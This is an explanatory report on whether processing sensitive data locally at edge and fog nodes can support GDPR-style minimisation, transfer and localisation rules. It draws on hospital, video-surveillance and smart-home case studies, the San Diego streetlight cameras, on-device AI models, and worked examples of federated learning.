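# Processing Sensitive Data Locally at Edge and Fog Nodes as a Basis for AI Data-Governance Rules

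## Edge nodes, fog nodes and the data rules they are meant to serve

Edge computing and fog computing do much of their processing on machines near the source of the data. In cloud computing, the more familiar arrangement, a phone, camera or hospital scanner sends what it records to a large data centre, often run by another company and sometimes in another country. An edge or fog system processes the recording nearby and sends on something smaller, such as a count, an alert or a diagnosis. Engineers first wanted this for speed. It has since attracted people who write data laws or have to comply with them, because a recording that never leaves the building seems unable to end up in a foreign data centre or an AI company's training set.

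### One scanner, three places

A hospital CT scanner records a few hundred X-ray images of each patient, slice by slice. These images, as first recorded, are the *raw data*. The workstation beside the scanner is an *edge node*, a computer at or near the source of the data, as is a phone. If the hospital belongs to a group, the group may run a server that receives data from all its hospitals. That server is a *fog node*, a computer between the edge and the central cloud. The *cloud* in this example is the data centre of the company that developed the AI software for reading scans, and it may be on another continent. A *derived result* is anything these computers work out from the images and send onward, such as a measurement, a warning or a draft report.

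Pallas, Raschke and Bermbach (2019), in *Fog Computing as Privacy Enabler*, describe a chain of this kind that they were building with a national hospital group in Europe. The edge combines each patient's examination data into a summary. The hospital's data centre replaces the patient's identity with a code (pseudonymisation). The group's data centre then merges many patients' data into aggregate figures, and only those go to outside researchers. The most identifying data stays nearest the patient. The paper reports only early results, which were promising, so it is better evidence of what the design looks like than of how well it protects patients.

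Engineers use "edge" and "fog" loosely. In *Fog Computing Conceptual Model*, Iorga, Feldman and colleagues (2018) wrote definitions for the US standards agency NIST because they found no consensus on how the two differ. They count phones and sensors as part of the edge. In *All One Needs to Know about Fog Computing and Related Edge Computing*, Yousefpour, Fung and colleagues (2018) place the edge one step away from the device, at a Wi-Fi access point or gateway, and report that telecoms companies usually use the term for their own base stations and access networks. "Processed at the edge" could therefore describe a computer in a hospital scanning room or one in a phone company's network, and a contract or statute that relied on the phrase would not specify where the data must be processed.

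Privacy was a late addition to the case for edge and fog computing. Satyanarayanan (2017), in *The Emergence of Edge Computing*, traces the idea to the content delivery networks of the late 1990s, which kept copies of web pages near their readers so that the pages loaded faster. Cloud data centres later put computing far from users again. In one set of measurements, the average round trip to the nearest Amazon data centre took 74 milliseconds, too slow for uses such as augmented reality. Bonomi, Milito and colleagues at the network-equipment maker Cisco introduced the term "fog computing" in 2012 and based their case for it on delay, mobility and geographical spread. Satyanarayanan included privacy among four benefits of nearby computers, but in 2019 Pallas and colleagues thought the field had largely neglected it. Varghese, de Lara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Arguments for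 Edge Computing Research*, placed privacy and sovereignty last of five arguments and described the research on them as early but encouraging.

This history matters for regulation because a filter designed to save bandwidth discards bulky data, and the size of data has little to do with how sensitive it is. A chest CT can take up hundreds of megabytes, while the patient's name and diagnosis take up a few dozen bytes.

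### Data for using a model and data for training one

An AI developer can want the hospital's scans for two purposes, and local processing works differently for each.

When a doctor submits a scan to a finished model for an answer, a step engineers call inference, the scan is user data. *A Cloud–Edge System for Multimodal Clinical Screening in Resource-Constrained Rural Settings* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which seventeen small diagnostic tools at the clinic read scans, heart traces and other recordings, and a large language model in the cloud summarizes the findings. The system sent only about 6.5 kilobytes of structured findings to the cloud, roughly a thousandth of what the cloud-only versions sent. It sent no raw images, video or signals, but it did send the patient's demographics, symptoms and medical history, along with clinicians' notes.

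In that system's design, the component that chooses which tools to run belongs to the clinic's side. In the tests, however, this component was Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, large commercial models that customers normally reach over the internet. Anyone relying on the boundary between clinic and cloud would have to check which side the component actually ran on.

A hospital can also keep the whole model on site. The radiology server in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) is in the hospital's own data centre, accepts requests only from the hospital's internal network, and runs the model on a separate network with no outbound route. The design still allows an optional outbound connection for narrow purposes, such as checking logins against the clinic's user directory. The hospital could run the model itself because the developer had released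 the model's weights, the values set during training, which is the other use of data.

A model is at bottom a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are the *weights*, and training is the process of adjusting them. Imagine a toy model with a single weight. It estimates how many days a patient will stay in hospital by multiplying the diameter of a growth on the scan, in centimetres, by that weight, which starts at 0.5. One patient in the training data had a 4 cm growth and stayed 3 days. The model's estimate is 2 days. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, here 1, and calculus gives the rate at which that error changes as the weight changes:

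$$2 \times (2 - 3) \times 4 = -8$$

This figure is the *gradient*. The minus sign means that raising the weight would lower the error, and the size shows how strongly the error responds. Training therefore moves the weight in the opposite direction, by a small fraction of the gradient. If that fraction is one hundredth, the weight rises to 0.58 and the estimate for this patient to 2.32 days. Large models are trained the same way, with billions of weights adjusted at once, averaging over a batch of records and repeating the step many times.

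Now suppose that the scans stay in the hospital and the workstation there does the arithmetic. It sends the developer a *model update*, which is either the gradient, −8, or the changed weight, 0.58. In federated learning, several hospitals pool such updates to build one shared model. But the −8 was calculated from one patient's 4 cm growth and 3-day stay, so a developer who knows the old weight and the size of the growth can work out exactly how long that patient stayed. Real updates mix many records and many weights, which makes this calculation harder but not impossible in principle.

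The same scan can also be used for both purposes. If the developer stores the scans doctors submit, it can train its next model on them.

### Three kinds of rule

*Data minimisation* limits how much personal data an organisation handles. The EU's main data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The UK's regulator, the ICO, which applies the same wording, advises organisations to identify the minimum they need and hold no more. Article 25(1) makes minimisation an engineering duty for the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. The controller must adopt measures to implement the principle both when choosing a system and while running it,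 taking account of cost, risk and the state of the art. Filtering data at the scanner is a natural way to do this, and Pallas and colleagues present staged filtering as a means of compliance. But the data must be necessary wherever it is processed, and the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* covers collection as well as processing. A hospital that scans more of the body than the diagnosis needs therefore has a minimisation problem even if every image stays on its own server.

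*Conditions on cross-border transfers* apply when personal data go to a country outside the EU. *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, a copy of the GDPR's Chapter V published by the Luxembourg regulator, CNPD, gives them in full. Under Article 44, they cover both the first transfer and any onward transfer from the recipient to another country. The simplest route, in Article 45, is a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. Without one, the sender can use safeguards under Article 46, such as standard contract clauses, provided that the people concerned have enforceable rights. Otherwise, the sender can rely on the exceptions in Article 49, such as explicit consent. Under Article 48, the EU recognises orders from foreign courts and agencies to hand over data only if the orders rest on an international agreement, though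 the sender may still use the chapter's other grounds for transfer. Chapter V does not ban transfers, and plenty of data leave the EU lawfully. Its conditions do not apply between EU countries, and the Czech regulator, ÚOOÚ, notes in *International transfers* that nobody may restrict transfers between member states on data-protection grounds alone. A hospital in Prague therefore gains nothing under Chapter V merely by processing its scans in Prague rather than Dublin.

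*Data localisation rules* require an organisation to store or process certain data within a territory, however good the protection elsewhere. The GDPR is not a localisation rule, but where no adequacy decision exists, Article 49(5) allows EU or national law to restrict transfers of specific categories of data for important reasons of public interest. Member states must notify the Commission of such restrictions. Localisation rules are common in health, and Pallas and colleagues note that health regulations often confine records to one country or even one facility. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a hospital platform that can move to a regional cloud or to the hospital's own machines where local law requires it, with no change to the logic that coordinates its parts. Of the three kinds of rule, localisation rules are the ones an edge node serves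 most directly, though the wording matters, because a rule that required only local storage might leave the hospital free to send a second copy abroad.

The GDPR may change. In October 2026, the EU's member governments agreed on a negotiating position for amending it. White (2026) reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data and still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

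### Where the data sit and who controls them

*Data residency* is the fact, or the promise, that data are held in a given place. Control is the power to read them, copy them or change the software that handles them. Data can easily reside in one place while someone elsewhere has control. Pallas and colleagues cite Amazon's "Outpost" racks as an example of local execution under the customer's control. These servers stand on the customer's premises and run Amazon's standard cloud services, but Amazon manages them. The customer controls the hardware, but its control of the software is much less clear. A hospital with such a rack has data residency but shares control with Amazon.

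The NIST definitions allow for the same split. Iorga and colleagues call a fog node "private" when it serves a single organisation, even if a third party owns, manages and operates it, on or off the organisation's premises.

Control is also possible without residency. A hospital could encrypt its scans, keep the key, and store the unreadable files abroad. This is of limited use for AI because, as Pallas and colleagues point out, a cloud provider typically needs unencrypted data to do anything substantial with them. In *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for distributing AI work among different operators' machines, a government's sovereignty over its computing still depends partly on keys, along with governance, software supply chains, the origin of models and enforceable controls. The location of the servers is not sufficient by itself.

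### The four questions

Advocates of edge computing often run these matters together. *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026), a survey of the field, states that edge computing "ensures" both that patient data remain inside the hospital's network and that the hospital complies with health-data law such as HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute. The system that Chan and colleagues built is an edge system, and it sends medical histories to the cloud by design. To know whether local processing can support a given rule, one has to ask four things about the particular system:

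1. Where does it process the raw data?
2. Who can reach them?
3. What do the results disclose?
4. Who can check?

Suppose the hospital processes its images in the best possible place. The workstation beside the scanner analyses every image, and the system has no function for sending them anywhere.

The scanner's manufacturer may still have a maintenance login. An engineer abroad who logs in to fix a fault can view the images without copying any files, and the law may treat that viewing as a transfer.

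The results may also expose the patient. The workstation might send the developer one line of text: male, 34, the name of a small town, a rare tumour. Even without an image, that line may fit only one man. If the workstation is training a model, it sends a list of numbers that nobody can read by eye, but such a number can reveal the length of a hospital stay, as in the toy model above. Whether the law still counts these results as personal data is a separate question.

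The developer also cannot verify what happens to the images, because it sees only the text that the workstation sends. A workstation that deletes its images after analysis can send exactly the same line of text as one that uploads a copy elsewhere every night. A regulator who relies on the hospital's description is hardly better placed. The hospital cannot leave proof to the regulator, because the accountability principle, as the ICO explains, requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it collects and holds only the personal data it needs.

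Pallas and colleagues found the same gaps in their own video-surveillance system, in which a small computer near the camera analyses the footage and keeps it for a few days. They had to add a court-order requirement for face searches and for retrieving stored footage to govern access, and an audit trail to deter misuse, because local processing provided neither. The system also sends some clips to the cloud, and these show the people it was looking for.

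## Filtering and summarising data before they leave the site

Pallas and colleagues sort the privacy uses of fog computing into four patterns. These patterns protect privacy by changing which parties receive the data, whereas encryption hides data from a party that holds them. One system can combine several patterns.

| Pattern | What enters | What leaves | Which risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution on premises | The provider's software, which runs on the customer's raw data | Results the customer agrees to send | The provider reads or reuses the raw data |
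| Filtering in stages | Raw data at the first stage, and each stage's output at the next | Less detail after every stage | A breach or misuse at the cloud end exposes everything |
| Separate data stores | Data from one site or for one purpose | Answers to queries, or extracts | Someone links records about many people |
| Control of placement | Data, with rules on where they may go | Copies, to permitted places only | Data end up in a country or building where the law forbids them |

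### The patterns in use

Pallas and colleagues tried on-premises execution with a manufacturer of high-precision machines. The service was meant to predict when customers' machines would need maintenance. This requires detailed operating data, which factory owners hesitate to share because it reveals how their factories run. A desktop-class computer for each machine therefore analysed the data on the owner's premises, and the manufacturer received selected aggregates in specific cases. If its agreement with the owner allowed, the manufacturer could also receive analysis results covering the previous 24 hours and use them to improve its prediction models, so the contract determined how much data it had for training. The manufacturer's position resembles an AI developer's, although the secrets in this case were commercial. The pattern assumes that the owner controls the computer, which is doubtful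 when the vendor manages it remotely.

The paper illustrates filtering in stages with the hospital chain, which ends in figures aggregated across patients at the group's data centre. Someone who broke into that last store would find no individual records, but the figures could still reveal information about a single patient. Suppose the group reports that 40 patients with a rare condition, all now discharged, spent a total of 320 days in hospital. A month later it reports 41 patients and 343 days. Anyone who sees both reports can subtract to learn that the new patient stayed 23 days. Adding random noise, which the paper mentions as an optional part of a filter, would make this calculation less precise.

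Separate stores make it harder to link records in bulk. In a central database, one query can match footage from every camera in a city. If each camera's footage is kept in its own store, and different companies run the stores, an analyst needs access to every store. Pallas and colleagues concede that someone could still link the records of a single person.

Controlling where data is placed is the pattern closest to a data localisation rule, and the least developed. Pfandzelter, Japke and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Data Replication and Distribution in the Fog with FReD*, present software that lets an application control which nodes hold copies of its data. They also report that few such nodes were available. Customers could not yet rent computing at sites such as mobile-phone masts as they could from a cloud provider, so the applications researchers had in mind remained hypothetical.

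If the patterns work as intended, a thief who breaks into the cloud finds less data there, and the cloud operator cannot put recordings it never received to a new use, such as training a face-recognition model. These gains are plausible but hard to quantify. Pallas and colleagues wrote to persuade readers that privacy would drive the adoption of fog computing, and their case studies show that ordinary hardware can handle the processing. They do not report trying to attack the systems or measuring what the results disclose.

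### The video system in detail

The video case is based on an earlier paper from the same research group. In *Public Video Surveillance*, Grambow, Hasenburg and Bermbach (2018) designed a way for police to search for a wanted person without sending all footage to the cloud. An officer submits photographs of the person and picks an area. A court or a senior officer from another department must then approve the search. The cloud trains a face-recognition model on the photographs and sends it to the small computers attached to the cameras in that area. Each computer compares passing faces with the model and uploads a clip when it finds a match. A log records every step, and each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, which makes later tampering detectable.

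The laboratory prototype combined three Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers, with Amazon's cloud. One of the Pis overheated under a normal load and never worked again. The analysis also slows down as the number of faces grows, so in a crowded place the computer may catch up only at quieter times and would have to store the crowd's footage until then.

Grambow and colleagues proposed, but did not build, the local store of footage that Pallas and colleagues describe. It would hold 24 to 72 hours of video, which officers could retrieve on site, for example with a portable drive. Access to stored footage by court order is therefore an untested proposal.

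A face-matching filter can also pick the wrong person. Grambow and colleagues call the recognition reliable in the laboratory but give no error rate. Suppose the cameras capture 100,000 faces a day and the filter wrongly matches one in 10,000 to a given wanted person. Police would then receive about ten clips of innocent people a day from each search, or about 200 from twenty simultaneous searches. The design also sends some sensitive data out to every participating camera computer, in the form of a biometric model of the person police are looking for.

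### A filter that pixelates people

Silva, Diniz and Gonçalves (2025) give more measurements in *Leveraging Edge and Fog Resources While Complying with EU's GDPR*. Their example is a Bosch site in Ovar, Portugal, where warehouse cameras track stock and inevitably record workers too. The company needs to anonymise each frame before anyone stores or sends it. In their system, a nearby computer takes a frame, locates any people, steadies the detections, pixelates those areas and makes the result available to the cloud.

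The test used three Raspberry Pis and two cameras, each supplying ten frames a second. In about four minutes, the system captured 2,728 frames and sent 156. It dropped the other 94.3 percent, mainly because finding the people in a frame took an average of 3.1 seconds. The frames it sent arrived 3.42 seconds late. When one computer served both cameras at their top speeds, the delay doubled to 6.93 seconds. In another test, the researchers added and removed devices seven times, and the system took an average of 51 seconds to recover.

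Dropping 94 percent of the frames did little to protect privacy, because the system discarded whatever it had no time to process, and one clear frame is enough to identify a worker. Privacy depends on how often the detector misses a person, which Silva and colleagues did not measure. At the rate in the test, the system would send about 18,000 frames in an eight-hour shift. If half of them showed a worker and the detector missed one worker in a hundred, about 90 recognisable images would reach the cloud per shift. Silva and colleagues nevertheless state that personal information is guaranteed never to reach central storage.

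The software that assigns work to the computers is a second weak point because it accepts as true every notice that a device has joined or left the network. A forged notice could in principle let an outsider's machine process raw video. If the delays were too long, an operator would have to buy faster hardware, as the paper recommends for demanding uses, or let some footage through unfiltered.

### Forty-three gigabytes and twenty-four numbers

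Even a filter that makes no mistakes can disclose a great deal. Imagine a camera in the hallway of a home where one person lives. It records at 4 megabits per second, which is half a megabyte per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

$$0.5 \times 86{,}400 = 43{,}200 \text{ megabytes} \approx 43 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A small computer in the house analyses the video, deletes it, and sends out only the number of times someone passed the camera in each hour. From midnight to midnight, one Tuesday looks like this:

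0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 5, 3, 1, 0

At one byte per number, the filter has shrunk the data by a factor of 1.8 billion, but the 24 numbers still suggest that the resident gets up after six, leaves before nine and comes home after six in the evening. From a few weeks of these numbers, a burglar could learn which hours are safe, and several days of zeros would mean a holiday. The same 24 numbers from a railway station would reveal almost nothing about any one traveller. How much the numbers reveal about a person depends on how many people each count covers and what the recipient already knows about them, and the reduction in data size doesn't measure either.

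Household data can reveal private information even without pictures. Lodge, Crabtree and Brown, in *Developing GDPR Compliant Apps For The Edge*, note that electricity-meter readings can show whether anyone is at home. *Decentralizing Privacy Enforcement for Internet of Things Smart Objects* (2018) gives an example of working out the number of people in a house from temperature and electricity use together.

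A public building is an easier case. *CDBB West Cambridge Digital Twin* (2022) describes cameras that count people in the public part of a building and are meant to eventually send their counts over LoRaWAN, a low-power radio network too slow to carry images in practice. This limit is a useful safeguard because nobody can remove it by changing a setting. However, the devices also have a Wi-Fi connection for debugging, which anyone nearby with the password can use. LoRaWAN could also easily carry the 24 numbers from the hallway, so its low speed does not protect data that small.

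### The video behind San Diego's traffic counts

San Diego used this kind of filter across the whole city. In December 2016 its council approved a contract to put sensors, including cameras, on about 4,200 streetlights. According to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020), each streetlight converted its recordings into coded events every five minutes and sent those to the cloud. A red Subaru, for example, was coded as a vehicle of a certain size passing at a certain time and speed in a certain direction. The raw video stayed on the streetlight for five days, until new footage overwrote it.

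City staff had chosen the locations for traffic and planning purposes, without the police. In August 2018, police investigating a homicide asked for footage. By January 2020 they had made requests in more than 200 investigations, mostly of serious crimes but also of vandalism and illegal dumping. The police credited the cameras with helping to solve more than 100 crimes. In one murder case, they followed a suspect on streetlight video for ten blocks, until he took off his mask. They could trace his route even though the footage was spread over many streetlights. Pallas and colleagues concede that separate stores may allow this kind of linking.

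The traffic counts required only the latest few minutes of video, so storing it for five days was a choice. The City Attorney's Office pointed out that the city could set the storage time to zero, as Portland, Oregon, had done with the same equipment. Under the 2019 police procedure, private property was to be obscured from officers' view where possible, but officers could see what the cameras had recorded there with the owner's consent or, for felonies, a court order. If the cameras had blanked out those areas before recording, officers would have had no footage of them to retrieve.

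San Diego then had trouble turning the cameras off. Voice of San Diego, a local news outlet, reported that the city asked Ubicquia, which had taken over the system, to shut everything down in June 2020. Ubicquia switched off the traffic and environmental data but kept the cameras running for the police, free of charge. For a time, the system produced raw video without the counts that had justified it. The mayor ended police access in September, but the cameras shared a power supply with the lights and went on recording. When the city asked Ubicquia to set the storage time to zero, the company's chief executive refused to do so until the city paid its bill for the previous year. The recordings were stored on city streetlights, but the city's spokesperson said that only Ubicquia could decrypt them.

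The 2019 procedure barred licence-plate readers from the streetlights to protect privacy, but the limits on the cameras later loosened. The City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023) announced a new system of 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers. San Diego Police Department policy allowed officers to keep the system's video for up to 15 days. *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026) reported that on 16 November 2026 the council voted to suspend the plate readers and rejected the policy for using the cameras.

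### Who can change the filter

Regulators favour local processing partly because they expect it to leave people in control of their data. In its guidance for connected cars, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) advises designers to process data in the car or on the driver's phone whenever possible, and to ask whether they really need to export it. According to the law firm Houthoff, the board reasons that local processing guarantees users sole and full control of their data and reduces the risks from third parties, cloud processing and cyberattacks.

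Local processing gives users that control only if nobody else can change the software. Amazon offered a setting that kept voice recordings on the device, but only on three Echo smart speaker models and only for US users whose devices were set to English. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Amazon told users of the setting it would stop working on 28 March 2025, after which their recordings would go to the company's cloud. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* quotes Amazon's explanation that its generative AI features rely on the cloud's processing power.

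*PFirewall* (2021) proposes a filter that the resident controls, placed between a home's gadgets and the hub or cloud service that runs them, because the companies behind those services are unlikely to help reduce data collection. It passes on only the data that the home's automation rules need. If the only rule is to turn on a lamp when someone enters after dark, it doesn't forward motion reports at noon. Because the gadgets encrypt their traffic, PFirewall poses as the hub to the gadgets and as the gadgets to the hub.

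Databox goes further by moving the whole service into the home. *Personal Data* (2015) proposed it as a way for people to see and negotiate what happens to their data, alongside services such as Facebook and Gmail. *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things* (2018) describes the procedure. A company that wants to use household data submits an app with a list of the data sources it needs and the processing it will do. The resident approves the list, the app runs on a box in the home, and the box logs each transaction. Lodge and colleagues add that every app runs in isolation and needs an expiring digital token each time it reads a data store. Only query results leave the home.

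Lodge and colleagues also built a tool that warns developers about inferences that can be drawn from their apps' data. A phone's motion sensor, for example, measures acceleration along three axes, which can reveal the user's gender when sampled at least 15 times a second. The tool flags this when an app combines all three axes with the user's name, and removes the flag if the app uses only two. Because the tool relies on rules written in advance, it would miss an inference that nobody has listed. When an app exports personal data, the tool reminds the developer to minimise the data but leaves the decision to the developer.

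Few designs in this field have strong evidence that they work. *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy protections for smart homes, found that 63 of the academic papers it examined, about 54 percent, had data minimisation as an aim. Only three of all the papers it examined offered a formal proof.

Residents may also struggle to run a filter themselves. Piasecki, Chen and McAuley (2022), in *Putting the Right P in PIMS*, support home data platforms but cite legal scholar Daniel Solove's argument that even well-informed people cannot manage their privacy separately with every organisation that holds their data. The problem is worse for children and for adults with cognitive disabilities. Databox was still a prototype when Piasecki and colleagues wrote, and they expected resistance from companies that profit from collecting data centrally.

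## Running and training AI models where the data are held

A small program on a cheap computer can count people in a hallway, but explaining a scan or drafting a letter takes a far larger AI model. The raw data can stay on site only if that model runs there too. Training a model on site is even harder, because training needs more memory than running the model does, and one phone or hospital rarely holds enough data.

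### Running the whole model on site

Memory is the main limit, because a processor needs quick access to the model's weights and each weight usually takes up two bytes. Engineers can compress each weight to one byte or less (quantisation), but this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Google's Gemma 4 models, which anyone can download, illustrate what hardware is needed to run AI models of different sizes in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*, the two smallest versions, E2B and E4B, run on devices with 6 and 8 gigabytes of memory respectively. The two phones Artificial Analysis uses for testing in *Consumer Inference Systems*, an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, each have 12 gigabytes. The largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion weights, which take up 62 gigabytes at two bytes each. The Next Web (2026) reported that it fits on one Nvidia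 H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital could run it on a single server.

The small versions are fast enough to use. In the speed tests in Google's *Gemma 4*, a guide for developers, E2B writes 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on the Galaxy. On a Raspberry Pi 5 it writes 8 a second, after a wait of nearly 8 seconds. They are also much weaker, as these scores from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* show:

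| Test (percent correct) | E2B, for phones | E4B, for phones | 31B, for workstations and servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4 | 58.6 | 84.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 37.5 | 42.5 | 89.2 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 44.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| Retail customer service with software tools (τ2-bench) | 29.4 | 57.5 | 86.4 |

The smallest model fails about 70% of the retail tasks. These tests are deliberately hard, so the loss is probably smaller for jobs such as summarising a letter.

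Phone models are also improving quickly. E2B scored 37.5 percent in mathematics, compared with 20.8 percent for Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model from March 2025. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the older model answered without a separate reasoning stage, which may explain some of the gain.

A hospital with its own server can run any open-weight model (one whose weights are published) that fits on its hardware. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag varies with the skill and with who measures it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* placed that Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

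The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, so it needs at least 13 H100 chips. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one gaming graphics card. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests.

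### Falling back on a server, or splitting the model

Apple combines a model on the device with larger ones on servers. The larger of the two on-device models it announced in June 2026 has 20 billion weights, too many for a phone's working memory. The device keeps them in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) tested this model on a Mac. Together with its safety models, it used about 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class, but it ranked last of four models on 20 mathematics problems. In its guide for developers, which Simon quotes, Apple advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

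Apple's server models handle the harder requests, and the most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple promises that its servers never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. Outsiders can check that promise only with evidence from the servers.

Simon adds that an app must choose the server model itself. Two apps on the same phone could therefore treat the same medical letter differently, one processing it on the phone and the other sending it to a data centre. A rule requiring user data to stay in the country would have to cover the fallback server as well as the phone. A hospital that wants certainty can block the outbound connection and accept worse answers to hard questions.

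Split inference is a compromise between running a model on the device and running it on a server. A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The device runs the first few layers and sends their output to a server, which runs the rest. The device needs to hold only a small part of the model, and the server never receives the original photograph or text.

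The intermediate values can be smaller than the original for photographs, but they are usually much larger for text. Suppose a language model represents each token as 4,096 two-byte numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. The same token takes up perhaps four bytes as text, so the device sends roughly 2,000 times as much data as it would if it sent the words.

Split inference saves memory on the device, but generating text requires a round trip for every token, because each new token has to pass through the device's layers before the server can produce the next. Satyanarayanan cites an average round trip of 74 milliseconds to an Amazon data centre. At that speed, a 200-token answer would spend about 15 seconds in transit. The server also has access to the answer because it runs the last layers. The device sends the server intermediate values for every word the user types, and an attacker can sometimes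 reconstruct the input from them.

### A round of federated averaging

Training can stay local through federated learning, the pooling of model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the idea and gave a practical method for it, federated averaging. AEPD (2025), the Spanish data-protection regulator, describes the usual procedure:

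1. A central server sends the current model to each node.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each node sends back a model update.
4. The server combines them into one model and sends that out for the next round.

Training stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the model is accurate enough. In a variant without a central server, the nodes exchange weights directly.

The server combines the weights by taking an average in which nodes with more records count for more. If node $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records in total, and its weight after local training is $w_k$, then the new shared weight is

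$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Take the toy model of hospital stays, which multiplies the diameter of a growth by a single weight. Hospital A has 800 records and arrives at a weight of 0.50. Hospital B has 200 records and arrives at 0.10. The server computes

$$\frac{800}{1000} \times 0.50 + \frac{200}{1000} \times 0.10 = 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42$$

For a patient with a 4 cm growth, hospital A's own model predicts a stay of 2 days, hospital B's predicts 0.4 days, and the shared model predicts 1.68 days. The shared model fits A's patients fairly well, but the stays it predicts for B's patients are about four times as long as they should be. Adding more hospitals like A would improve the model's average accuracy but make its predictions for B worse.

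Pooling the hospitals' records might not have given the same 0.42, depending on how the hospitals train. If each hospital adjusts its weight by a single step on all its records before every average, the result is identical to pooled training. But the hospitals then have to exchange weights after every step, and training can take many thousands of steps. McMahan and colleagues let the nodes take many steps between exchanges, which cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100.

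The saving has a drawback when the nodes' data differ. Suppose each hospital trains until its own weight can improve no further. If the growths at A and B have the same range of sizes, pooled training gives 0.42, the same as federated averaging. If B's growths are twice as wide as A's, each of B's records has four times the effect on the weight, and pooled training gives 0.30. Federated averaging would still give 0.42 however many rounds it ran, because each hospital would return to its own best weight every time. Real systems stop local training much earlier, which reduces the difference from pooled training but does not remove it. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, note that nodes can differ in the outcomes they record, in the features of their data and in how much data they have.

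### Millions of phones

AEPD distinguishes federated learning across many devices, such as phones that each hold only the data their owner has produced, from federated learning across a few institutions, such as hospitals or banks, that each hold a lot of data.

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is a well-documented example of training models on phones. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google uses federated learning to improve suggestions and corrections while what people type stays on their phones. The models are very small by today's standards. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives sizes of 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, depending on the vocabulary. Google trains a separate model for each language and region, on a population of between 0.8 million and 16.6 million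 phones. About 6,500 phones take part in each round, and training runs for several thousand rounds.

Even the smallest model generates a lot of traffic at this scale. At four bytes per weight, each update is 9.6 megabytes, so the 6,500 phones together send about 62 gigabytes per round, or 187 terabytes over 3,000 rounds. The burden on each owner is light because a phone takes part only occasionally.

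Phones also drop out. A phone can take part only when it meets conditions such as charging and being on an unmetered network, and a round succeeds only if enough phones report back. Losing nodes can slow training and skew the model. If hospital B lost its connection in the example above, the shared weight would be 0.50 and B's patients would have no influence on that round. Phones are unlikely to drop out at random. People without home Wi-Fi probably contribute less, so their writing may have less influence on the keyboard's model.

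Training on phones does not seem to have reduced accuracy for Google. In 2018, Hard and colleagues at Google found that a keyboard model trained on phones predicted the next word better than one trained on a server. They attributed this partly to the data, since what people type on their phones is better training material for a keyboard than what the server had.

### A handful of hospitals

Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, connected university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig to a server in Darmstadt. The hospitals' computers trained a model to mark cancerous tissue on microscope slides. The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap between the model's markings and the correct ones) to 1 (an exact match). On bowel cancer slides, the federated model scored 0.754. A model trained on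 all the slides in one place scored 0.719, and models trained at single hospitals did worse.

The paper concludes that federated training did not reduce accuracy in this setting, but the evidence is weak because the comparison used only 12 training cases. The federated model's scores at the three hospitals ranged from 0.691 to 0.822, a spread nearly four times as large as its lead over the pooled model. The slides also came from public datasets that the researchers distributed among the hospitals' computers. The project therefore tested the networks, firewalls and hardware under real conditions, but left training on the hospitals' own patient data for later.

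The experiment ran into the usual difficulties. Leipzig, whose slides had originally come from Munich, had the lowest score on bowel cancer, while the other two hospitals used slides from Cologne. One hospital's Wi-Fi slowed to 30 megabits per second, and the whole group had to wait for the slowest member. Training on a larger set of breast-cancer slides took almost 14 hours, although the score had passed 0.75 after three.

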